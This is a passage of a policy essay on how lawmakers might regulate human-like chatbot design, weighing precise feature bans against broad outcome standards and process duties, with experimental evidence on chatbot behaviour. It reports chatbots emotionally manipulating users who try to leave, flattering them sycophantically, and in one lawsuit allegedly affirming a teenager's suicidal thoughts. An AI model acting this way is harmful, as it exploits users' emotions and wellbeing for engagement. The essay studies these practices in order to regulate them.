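# Feature-Level Rules and Outcome Standards for Regulating Human-Like AI Design

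## Human-like AI design and the two ways to regulate it

Anthropomorphic design makes a machine seem human, for example by giving it a name, a voice, claimed feelings or a memory of past conversations. It is common in chatbots, and lawmakers have recently begun to regulate it. Between August and November 2025, Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules for chatbots that people treat as companions, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026). Legislators in more than 30 American states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. The European Union had no law written for AI companions as of May 2026, though Negreiro and Anaç note in *The spread of AI companions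 and the challenges they generate* (2026) that its general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data may apply.

Lawmakers have regulated human-like AI design in two main ways. Some ban or require a specific feature, such as a message in which the chatbot claims to miss the user. Others forbid an outcome, such as manipulation or emotional dependence, and let firms work out how to avoid it. Manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for support in a way that the user struggles to reduce or that displaces human contact.

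The products fall into two overlapping groups. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a conversational AI that a firm builds, or a person uses, for a continuing social or emotional relationship. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, handles many tasks, but people also use it as a companion. JCOTS cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of the people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product sold for companionship. A law that covers only such products would miss most use of AI for emotional support.

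### Four layers of human-like design

The most visible human-like features are in the interface. A firm picks a name, a face or avatar, and a voice. It may also show the "typing" icon that messaging apps display while a person writes a reply, though here the icon is only decorative because no one is typing. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind survey of human-like features, treats names, voices and appearances as deliberately planned.

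A second layer is the wording of the replies. Many chatbots write in the first person, which developers often justify by ease of use, and some also claim feelings, opinions or a past. Akbulut and colleagues' catalogue includes sample lines such as "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger". *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) describes a real case in which a Meta chatbot joined a discussion in a Facebook group and claimed to have a gifted and disabled child.

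The relationship layer appears only over time. The software stores personal details and brings them up later, keeps a steady personality, sends unprompted messages, and declares affection. Replika also rewards users who log in on consecutive days. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, draws on earlier research in which reciprocity, trust and a good fit with the user's needs were enough to make a system feel socially engaging, whether or not it had feelings.

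Training is the deepest layer and the hardest to see. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people saying they cried at a film or laughed at a joke. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained such remarks. A chatbot can therefore claim to have cried at a film even though no designer asked for it. Developers then adjust the model, often using people's ratings of its answers, which can make it warmer and more agreeable. Too much of this leads to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers can also deliberately set how warm a model is. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers turned a model's relationship-seeking up and down, and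 people grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions.

Some of these layers are easier to specify in a law than others. An avatar is either on the screen or not, while warmth is a matter of degree, spread over every reply and not contained in any single line of code.

### Why people respond to a machine as if it were a person

The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword, applied a rule that broke the sentence into parts, and reassembled the parts into a reply. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program returned the clause with the pronouns changed. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask a patient to talk about boats without seeming ignorant of boats. The user assumes the question has a purpose and supplies the understanding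 that the program lacks.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, reports that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and "knew she was talking to a machine", asked to try it and after a few sentences asked him to leave the room. Other users also stayed captivated after the trick was explained to them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Later writers gave the name ELIZA effect to people's tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program has. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage reproduced in Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024). The story about his secretary is an anecdote, however, and the same archival project found signs that someone had tidied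 ELIZA's most famous transcript before publication.

Experiments in the 1990s gave the idea firmer support. Clifford Nass and his colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. Those who answered the questionnaire on the same computer rated it higher than those who used another computer or paper, much as a polite person would rate someone more kindly face to face. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied being polite to a machine. Byron Reeves and Nass generalised such results into the claim that people treat computers and television as real people and places, which they called the media equation. Their publisher, CSLI Publications, lists among their findings people's reactions to a computer's male or female voice and to large faces on a screen. *The Media Equation*, a First Look textbook chapter, quotes them as saying that people respond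 this way "even though they believe it is not reasonable to do so".

The effect may fade as a technology becomes familiar. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as a person. Modern chatbots are newer and far more human in manner, so the result does not settle how people react to them, but it does mean lawmakers cannot assume today's reactions will last.

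People who know they are talking to a chatbot still respond to it socially. One participant in *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT, described "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person". This weakens the case for the simplest remedy, a notice that the chatbot is not human. Both bills that JCOTS reviewed for Virginia would have required this notice every 30 minutes. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that such reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot and could deepen the distress of isolated users. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that some users confide in a chatbot because they believe a machine will not judge them. The researchers' paper is an opinion piece,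 but its argument is consistent with how ELIZA's users behaved sixty years ago.

### The harms lawmakers cite, and the benefits users report

The deaths of two teenagers helped draw legislators' attention to human-like AI design. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a sustained romantic exchange with a character on Character.AI. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued its maker, OpenAI. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) reports their allegation that, in the final exchange, the chatbot presented his suicidal thoughts as legitimate and something to be proud of.

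Fraser and colleagues call cases like these sentinel events. They are rare and do not establish that chatbots in general cause suicide, but they show plausible ways serious harm can happen. Fraser and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week, so even a low rate of harm would affect many people. JCOTS describes a study of over 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. The researchers chose people who had already reported harm, so these percentages cannot be generalized to ordinary users.

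Lawmakers also cite emotional dependence, withdrawal from friends and family, delusions that a chatbot affirms, and pressure to spend money or disclose private information. Children are a particular worry because their judgement and impulse control are still developing. JCOTS found little evidence so far linking any one design feature to these harms across a population, but it recommended legislation anyway, reasoning that waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks.

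Users report benefits from the same features. They describe a listener who is always available and does not judge, and some small studies have found less loneliness, depression and anxiety. Most of these studies lasted days or weeks. In one trial of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit had nearly disappeared by three. In a Common Sense Media survey that JCOTS cites, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills from the chatbot in their human relationships. *Digital Companionship* found that users mostly treated chatbots as a complement to human company and thought some of their needs could be met only by people. A law that simply forbade warmth would deprive users of some of these benefits.

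### Three legal forms for one behaviour

The choice of legal form is easiest to see with a single behaviour, such as a chatbot pleading with a user to stay after they type goodbye. Joshi and colleagues reproduce an example from the app Cute AI, in which a character begged the user not to "leave cruelly".

A feature-level rule bans or requires a named design feature, whatever its effect in the case at hand. An invented clause of this type might read:

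> An operator shall not provide a chatbot that, after a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, states or implies that it will be sad, lonely or hurt if the user leaves.

An outcome standard defines the duty by a result to avoid and leaves the means to the firm:

> An operator shall not design or operate a chatbot in a way that materially impairs a user's ability to end a conversation when the user wishes.

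A process duty obliges the firm to assess, test, monitor and document a risk. A court or regulator judges the firm's conduct, and the result does not decide the case:

> Before releasing a chatbot and every six months afterwards, an operator shall test whether the chatbot pressures users who try to leave. The operator shall keep records of the tests and take reasonable steps to reduce any pressure it finds.

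If the chatbot answers a goodbye with "I'll miss you, sleep well" and the user goes happily to bed, the operator has broken the first clause, although nobody was kept from leaving. The first clause would allow "Before you go, I worked out something surprising about you today" because it mentions no sadness, though it may keep people talking longer than a plea would. The second clause could cover this reply if someone can show that users stayed when they had meant to leave. The third clause might allow both replies, provided the operator had tested honestly and acted on the results.

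Bills combine feature-level rules with outcome standards. Virginia's Senate bill, for instance, paired the half-hourly notice with a duty to identify and mitigate emotional dependence. Expert advice also differs. JCOTS urges Virginia to regulate design features rather than content, and to require transparency as well. Fraser and colleagues want a general, open-ended duty of care because they think narrowly specified risks and procedures do not address the power firms gain over users' emotional lives.

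### Dark patterns, the closest earlier case

Lawmakers have dealt with designs that work against the user before. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a cookie banner that takes one click to accept but several steps to refuse. The term first described tricks on websites. Researchers have since extended it to games, social media and now chatbots, for which Joshi and colleagues list 37 patterns. Some of these are older tricks applied to chatbots. For example, ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button marked "Keep chatting" and an exit in small plain text labelled "This was helpful".

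A chatbot's plea when the user tries to leave resembles these tricks in purpose, since it also serves the firm by keeping the user. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit a bond with a human-like product. The plea is harder for a regulator to document than a button, which is the same for everyone who opens the page and can be captured in a screenshot. A chatbot generates a new goodbye each time, and the wording depends on the model's training, the operator's hidden instructions and everything the user has typed. Joshi and colleagues warn that their own sample conversations show how a pattern can appear and are not outputs that anyone could reproduce on demand.

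Intention is also harder to establish. A designer has to draw a misleading button, whereas a model's pleading goodbye can come from training on human text without anyone having chosen it. The firm still has some control over such patterns. Joshi and colleagues point out that they differ between platforms, which suggests that design choices matter, and that developers can tune a model to favour engagement. Users may also consent to these patterns. Few people want a hidden cancel button, but some users choose a romantic role-play in which a sad goodbye is part of the story.

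### Three questions for comparing the forms

Firms can circumvent a rule by following its wording while keeping the effect it was meant to prevent, as the teaser about "something surprising" does with the first clause above. An outcome standard is harder to circumvent in this way, but a firm can still dispute the result and argue that its users stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

Firms change their models and features constantly, and a list of banned features covers only what its drafters had seen or could imagine. JCOTS adds that research also lags behind these changes, since findings about a chatbot from 2022 may not hold for the same product in 2024. A broad duty can cover features nobody had thought of when the legislature voted, but firms may wait years for a court to explain what the duty requires.

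A regulator or court can enforce either clause only if someone detects a breach and proves it. For the feature-level clause, a transcript of one goodbye may be enough. For the outcome clause, an enforcer needs evidence of what users wanted and what they then did, and most of that evidence is in the firm's own logs.

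## What regulatory theory says about precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars debated this choice long before chatbots existed, mostly with drivers, pilots and taxpayers in mind. They call a precise command, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, a rule, and a broad one, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a standard. A feature-level rule is a rule in this sense, and an outcome standard is one kind of standard. British and Australian writers often use "principle" to mean roughly the same thing as "standard."

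The labels "rules-based" and "principles-based" fit single provisions better than whole bodies of law, so a drafter has to choose between them for each provision. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*, rejects the common belief that a complex regulatory system can fairly be called one or the other.

### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

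Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule allows before anyone acts, whereas a court or regulator decides whether an act met a standard after it happens. To set a speed limit, officials study roads and accidents once. If the law instead bans "unreasonable speed", every driver has to guess what that means and every judge has to work it out again. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, and standards more to apply.

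Suppose, using invented figures, that a legislature spends $1,000,000 on research, hearings and drafting for a rule against sad goodbyes, and each case under the rule then costs $1,000 to resolve. A broad duty not to pressure departing users costs $100,000 to pass and $10,000 per case. A "case" here means any time someone has to work out how the law applies, so a company lawyer's review of a new feature counts even if nobody sues.

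| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,050,000 | $600,000 |
| 100 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 200 | $1,200,000 | $2,100,000 |

The rule costs $900,000 more to write than the standard and saves $9,000 each time someone applies it, so it breaks even at 100 cases. But chatbots change quickly. If the legislature has to rewrite the rule every year for $450,000, each rewrite adds 50 cases to the break-even point. Over five years with four rewrites, the rule breaks even at 300 cases.

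The standard's cost per case may also fall as court decisions clarify its meaning. If 20 decisions clarified the duty enough to cut the cost of later cases to $2,000 each, even a rule that never needed rewriting would need 740 cases to break even. That saving lasts only while the old decisions still fit the product. A ruling about typed goodbyes is less useful once the chatbot speaks aloud and responds to the user's tone of voice.

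Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires. A two-person start-up can read a ban on sad goodbyes and obey it the same day, but it may not be able to pay for advice on what a standard means by "pressure".

Under this model, rules suit questions about chatbots that many firms face in the same form, such as how to word a notice that the user is talking to a machine, while standards suit cases where memory, voice and affection combine differently for each user. The large number of chatbot messages favours a rule only if one answer written in advance fits most of them.

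### How well the wording fits the purpose

A rule that is easy to apply can still fail by covering the wrong conduct. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, proposes three tests for a law's wording. Transparency means that the words have a well-defined meaning that their audience shares. Accessibility means that people can apply them to real situations without too much effort. Congruence means that they produce the behaviour the policymaker wants.

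Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. A ban on flying after the age of 60 is transparent, but it grounds safe pilots and may let dangerous younger ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the purpose, but people will disagree about which pilots it covers. Tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements might sort pilots accurately, but would be slow and difficult to use. Diver tries to fix each version and finds that each fix creates another problem. For instance, an exception for healthy 60-year-olds needs a definition of "healthy".

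The ban on sad goodbyes works like the age limit, and a duty not to impair users' ability to leave works like the "unreasonable risk" test. A chatbot equivalent of the tables might limit emotional language according to the user's age, daily hours of use and signs of distress. Firms would have to collect sensitive data about users just to find out which limit applied.

Diver also suggests measuring the three qualities by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must apply the law, though he considers this method expensive and imperfect. Agreement among their answers would indicate transparency, agreement with the lawmaker's intended answers would indicate congruence, and the time they took would indicate accessibility. A legislative committee could run this test before a vote by showing the same chatbot transcripts to developers and enforcement lawyers.

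Diver argues that the choice between precise and flexible wording depends on the circumstances. He expects precise wording for conduct that is easy to conceal, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and at agencies with crowded dockets. Both points support precise rules for chatbots, because conversations are private and a regulator could receive many complaints. He expects more flexible wording where mistakes are especially harmful, as with free speech. A ban that removed comforting words from a lonely person's conversations could also be a harmful mistake.

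Diver also gives a political reason for vagueness, arguing that large groups with different values find it easier to agree on an open-ended formula. A legislature might therefore pass a broad duty about emotional dependence because its members cannot agree on what a chatbot should be allowed to say. He separates the definition of an offence from the penalty, which he expects to be less precise. A statute could ban a specific feature and still let the court set the fine according to the harm.

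The philosopher Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains that some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is inevitable because a rule is a generalisation that people follow even in cases where it does not serve that purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs to protect diners from annoyance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in noisy people. Similarly, a ban on chatbots claiming feelings would block "I'm glad you called your sister" but miss a chatbot that keeps users online with flattery alone.

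The break-even calculation can include these errors. If the rule's mistakes cost users an average of $3,000 more per case than the standard's mistakes, the saving per case falls from $9,000 to $6,000 and the rule breaks even at 150 cases. If they cost $9,000 more, the saving disappears and the rule never breaks even.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, nevertheless defends rules, mainly as a way to allocate power. He considers the usual arguments from certainty and predictability overstated. A feature-level rule keeps the decision with the legislature. Under an outcome standard, the firm's product team decides every day what counts as dependence, and a judge may review that decision years later. Legislators who distrust the firms therefore have a reason to prefer a rule even if it fits imperfectly. Schauer also argues that rules in familiar legal systems have presumptive force,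 which a strong enough reason can override, so a judge might excuse a harmless breach.

### Why precise rules can produce less certainty

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite disputes the idea that precision brings certainty. In a passage quoted in Slaw's *Standards, Rules, and Law's Quest for Certainty* (2021), he prefers rules where the regulated conduct is simple and stable and involves no huge economic interests. In *Rules and principles* (2002), he expects principles to give more certainty where conduct is complex and fast-changing and a lot of money is at stake.

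His reasoning depends on how rich firms respond. A precise rule shows them exactly where the boundary is, and their advisers design something just outside it. Lawmakers then add another rule, and the advisers look for gaps between the two. After several rounds, each rule may still be precise, but it is hard to say what the law as a whole permits. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) makes the related point that attempts to get around simple commands can make complexity unavoidable.

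In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this kind of circumvention by firms "creative compliance" and argued that formalism, meaning reliance on clear rules and literal interpretation, leaves room for it. Picciotto's *Constructing Compliance* (2004) gives an example from British tax law. In 1967 the broadcaster David Frost set up a foreign partnership with a Bahamian company to exploit his television and film interests outside the UK. The tax authority called the company a sham, but the courts disagreed because the Bahamian business was properly managed and traded wholly abroad.

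A chatbot operator could respond to the ban on sad goodbyes by making the avatar droop, or by warning that a streak of daily conversations is about to end. Firms have worked around earlier bans on named designs in similar ways. With a chatbot, evasion can also happen without anyone planning it. If a developer trains a model to prolong conversations and filters out a list of banned phrases, training will tend to favour any other wording that keeps users talking.

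Braithwaite (2003), in *Making tax law more certain*, proposes that the legislature first write binding principles, then sets of rules for the most common transactions. The rules serve as examples, and if a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes precedence. For chatbots, the binding principle might be that an operator must not pressure users to stay, and a rule against sad goodbyes could serve as one example. An operator would break the law if it pressured users in a way that no example covered, but it could defend a chatbot's "I'll miss you, sleep well" by arguing that the message pressured nobody.

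The Australian Treasury tried principles-based drafting in its tax law. Pinder (2005), in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, argues that the resulting law can be more certain, simpler and more flexible, though he worked in the division responsible for the drafting.

Nursing homes provide more independent evidence. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) found that inspectors do not necessarily enforce precise rules more consistently than vague standards. American inspectors had hundreds of detailed requirements, too many to check properly, so different inspectors focused on different ones. Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards and could consider them all. Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that making part of the law more reliable can make the law as a whole less reliable. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because software can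 search transcripts for hundreds of banned phrases.

Broad principles are uncertain too. Picciotto argues that people agree on what a norm means only if they broadly agree on its purpose. In a survey he calls unscientific, he asked about half a dozen colleagues at a tax research centre how they understood a basic rule on deductions, and their answers differed significantly. Agreement about chatbots is likely to be harder, because a company selling romantic companions and a child-protection regulator may have quite different ideas of healthy attachment. Braithwaite recognises the problem and would have judges, practitioners and the wider community develop a shared understanding of the principles, but chatbot laws are too new to have one.

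### When broad principles fail

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks and other financial firms, tested regulation by general principles on a large scale in the 2000s. *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007) describes the FSA's campaign to make firms treat customers fairly, as one of its eleven principles required. Without adding any new rules, the FSA used speeches, guidance, supervision and the threat of enforcement to make firms review everything from product design to complaints.

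Black thought the benefits for consumers might be very great, but she also identified a serious gap, because it remained unclear how the FSA or the firms would measure whether they had achieved the FSA's six outcomes. One of these was that consumers could be confident that fair treatment was central to a firm's culture. She also reported critics' objections that principles leave firms uncertain, let regulators act retrospectively and allow firms to do the minimum. "Emotional dependence" creates the same measurement problem as "fair treatment". A firm could hold training sessions and write policies for years without anyone knowing whether its users had become less dependent.

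Black later argued, in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), that the approach can help build trust between regulators and firms but needs that trust to work. The financial crisis then damaged the approach's reputation. In 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that principles do not work with people who have none. Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013. The crisis does not prove that detailed rules would have done better, since banks had also found ways around precise rules on how much capital they must hold.

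Legal scholar Cristie Ford examined this record in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010) and still defended principles-based regulation, on three conditions. Regulators need enough staff, information and expertise to challenge the industry, the ability to deal with complex products, and a range of outside views so that they do not simply absorb the industry's assumptions. A chatbot regulator with no access to conversation logs and few people who understand how developers train models would fail the first two conditions, and under a broad duty it would end up accepting the firms' own account of what their products do.

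### Regulating the method, the result or the management

The FSA's approach combined several forms of regulation, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment or method, as a feature-level rule does. Performance-based regulation corresponds to an outcome standard. Management-based regulation corresponds to a process duty and requires a firm to write and follow its own plan for controlling its risks.

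Coglianese and Lazer base their recommendation on how similar firms are and how easily government can measure results. If results are easy to measure, a performance standard works well. If they are hard to measure but firms are alike, the regulator can identify a good method and require everyone to use it. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, they recommend management-based regulation. One of their examples is food safety, where inspectors cannot see most dangerous bacteria and factories differ, so regulators require each producer to find the points where contamination could occur and monitor them.

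Emotional dependence seems to pose the same kind of regulatory problem as bacteria in food. Dependence develops over months, has causes outside the chatbot, and appears in products as different as a romantic avatar and a homework assistant, so Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning supports a process duty. They also warn that a firm may write an adequate plan but not carry it out, especially where the public's interest conflicts with its own. An app that earns money from long conversations has this conflict.

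Other chatbot results are easier to measure. According to Manikandan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the law professor Lauren Willis wants firms to evaluate their designs against performance objectives that regulators set. A subscription website could measure how many of the customers who start to cancel finish doing so. A chatbot operator could count how many users are still talking ten minutes after typing goodbye. That count would not show who had wanted to leave, but a sharp rise after a redesign would give a regulator reason to ask why.

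Existing chatbot measures already differ in their strengths. Fraser and colleagues judge Australia's online safety code very strong on accountability but in need of more measures against harmful relationships. They call OpenAI's own policies world-leading on unhealthy relationships but light on accountability and transparency.

### Lists that courts can extend

Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein describe a form between rules and standards in their essay *Catalogs* (2015). A catalog lists specific items that have something in common and ends with words such as "and the like", which allow courts to add similar items. The lawmaker does not have to foresee everything, and firms get more guidance than from a standard alone. Parchomovsky and Stein argue that catalogs can provide certainty more cheaply than rules and with less inconsistency than standards. Some consumer laws already combine a general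 prohibition with a list.

A hypothetical chatbot catalog might prohibit "claims of sadness, appeals to guilt, threats to end the relationship, and similar ways of pressuring a user who wants to leave". A court could add a drooping avatar because, like the listed items, it relies on the user's concern for the chatbot. The teaser about "something surprising" is harder to add because it relies on curiosity. The words "ways of pressuring" might still cover it, so the drafter's description of what the items share matters as much as the items. A list that combined sad goodbyes, realistic voices and daily rewards would give a court little idea of what else counted as similar.

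Catalogs resemble Braithwaite's scheme, except that the practices listed in a catalog are prohibited and a court may only add to them. Braithwaite treats his examples as guidance that gives way to the principle. A catalog is therefore easier to enforce against a listed practice, but less lenient toward harmless uses of that practice.

### Where the theories disagree about chatbots

A UK government report on goals-based and rules-based regulation found little systematic evidence on how the two compare. Much of the advice above is drawn by analogy from tax, finance and aviation, and parts of it conflict with each other when applied to chatbots.

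Kaplow's model favours a rule against sad goodbyes if many firms face the same question. Braithwaite's argument favours a principle, because the products are complex and change quickly and there is a lot of money in them. The better choice may depend on the firm. A bank's customer-service bot earns nothing from making users feel guilty, so the bank will probably obey the rule. A companion app that depends on long conversations has a strong reason to look for another way to keep users talking, so the same rule could work badly for it.

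A harder conflict arises when the regulator is weak. Braithwaite recommends principles where powerful firms would exploit detailed rules, but under Ford's conditions, principles need a regulator strong enough to challenge those firms. A small agency facing a few very rich companies can neither keep updating its rules nor argue convincingly about dependence. Cheaper updates would help. If the agency could revise the list of banned features for $90,000, without new legislation, the rule in the earlier example would need only 10 extra cases a year to justify the cost of each revision, instead of 50. This would shift power from elected legislators to officials, which matters if one sees rules as a way of allocating power, as Schauer does.

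The theories also disagree about process duties. Coglianese and Lazer's framework recommends them here because results are hard to measure and firms differ, but these duties leave much of the judgement to the firm. Diver's point about conduct that is easy to conceal instead supports precise prohibitions. One transcript may prove that an operator broke the ban on sad goodbyes, but checking whether it carried out its own plan requires access to its records.

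## Choosing which design features to target: the experimental evidence

A ban on sad goodbyes from chatbots helps users only if those goodbyes affect them. Testing this requires randomly assigning people to chatbots that are identical except for that feature. Few studies of human-like chatbots do this. Many change a whole style at once, including warmth, first-person speech and promises of loyalty, while others only compare people who already use chatbots in different ways.

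Researchers also measure different outcomes. Some count minutes or messages, some ask people how close they feel to the chatbot, and a few track loneliness or mental health over several weeks. A feature can keep people talking longer without making them lonelier, and banning such a feature would do little to reduce loneliness.

### Goodbye messages

The clearest evidence on a single feature concerns how a chatbot replies when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often users say goodbye. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, though the share rose above half among the longest ones. A rule about goodbyes would therefore apply to a minority of conversations, but more often to those of the most involved users.

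The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The researchers reported an overall share of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the share to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left.

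To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 online participants talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then told them to say goodbye. Each person randomly received either a calm goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
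|---|---|---|
| A calm goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose up to 14 times, but that figure is only for the number of messages, and time spent rose about sixfold at most. The hypothetical ban on sad goodbyes would cover the least effective manipulative reply, the plea "I exist solely for you", but not the most effective one, the promise of "one more thing".

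That promise kept people talking by making them curious. In a sample of the conversations that continued after it, every participant asked about the missing information or otherwise showed interest. The other replies tended to provoke anger, and people who stayed after any of them did not report enjoying the chat more. Across 250 continued conversations, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, so they spent some of the extra time trying to end the chat. Forty-three percent answered politely, often softening their words as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

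In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser, a promise of "one more thing", worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The researchers also showed 1,137 people a written exchange and asked whether they would stop using the app. On a 100-point scale of intention to quit, the plea scored 70, the arm-grabbing 74 and the teaser 43, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. Firms may avoid the clumsiest tactics for fear of losing customers, but that fear gives them little reason to drop the teaser, the most effective tactic.

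The participants had no existing relationship with the chatbot and said goodbye only because the researchers told them to. The researchers did not measure dependence or wellbeing. The experiments therefore support a rule against obstructing people who try to leave, but provide much less evidence on whether obstructive replies make users emotionally dependent.

### Warmth, claimed feelings and flattery

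Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how children react to a warm chatbot style. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two written chats in which a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas. In one chat the chatbot wrote "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other it was kind but pointed out that AI does not experience feelings, and it described what many students go through.

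On five-point scales, the children rated the warm chatbot as more human-like than the plainer one (4.03 against 3.30), more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83). Among those who stated a preference, 67% of the children and 53% of the parents chose the warm style. Children who preferred the warm style had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. This is a correlation, but it suggests that children with more reason to seek comfort are more drawn to a chatbot that offers it.

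The children read the chats and did not take part in them. The chats differed in the student's opening line ("Today was awful" in one, "Today wasn't good" in the other) as well as in the chatbot's style. The study also cannot separate the effects of the promise of loyalty, the first-person voice and the missing disclaimer. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, because the gap was not statistically significant. Yet the raw gap in helpfulness, 4.29 against 3.88, was larger than the gap in trust, so the plainer style may have made the chatbot seem less helpful.

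*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a four-week experiment with live conversations. The researchers found a pattern in a language model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They produced five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern. The warmer versions joked, claimed emotions and life experiences, and confided in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday.

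Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased people's sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100, their sense of being understood by 10, and their wish for AI companionship in future by 6. People at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. After a month, the researchers found no difference in emotional or social health between the two groups.

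They also looked for people who became sadder at parting while enjoying the chats less, which they treat as an early sign of dependence. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm version was also used for emotional topics. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, but the higher rate comes from a combination of style and topic that resembles how people use companion apps.

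Attachment peaked at about half the maximum warmth, and people found the warmest version off-putting. Drafters of a list of banned features are likely to notice the most extreme lines first, such as a chatbot's claim to have had a childhood. A firm that removed only those lines might end up with a more appealing product. The researchers also estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already had a little over a quarter of the maximum warmth.

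*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides causal evidence about flattery. In its live experiment, people who talked to a flattering model rated themselves about half a point more likely to return to it, half a point less willing to repair a conflict, and about one point more convinced that they were in the right. Young adults' own accounts fit this result. Of the 15 aspects of chatbot design covered in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), only validation affected dependent users differently from others. But a sympathetic listener validates people too, so a statute could not easily single out harmful validation.

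### Voice, names and memory

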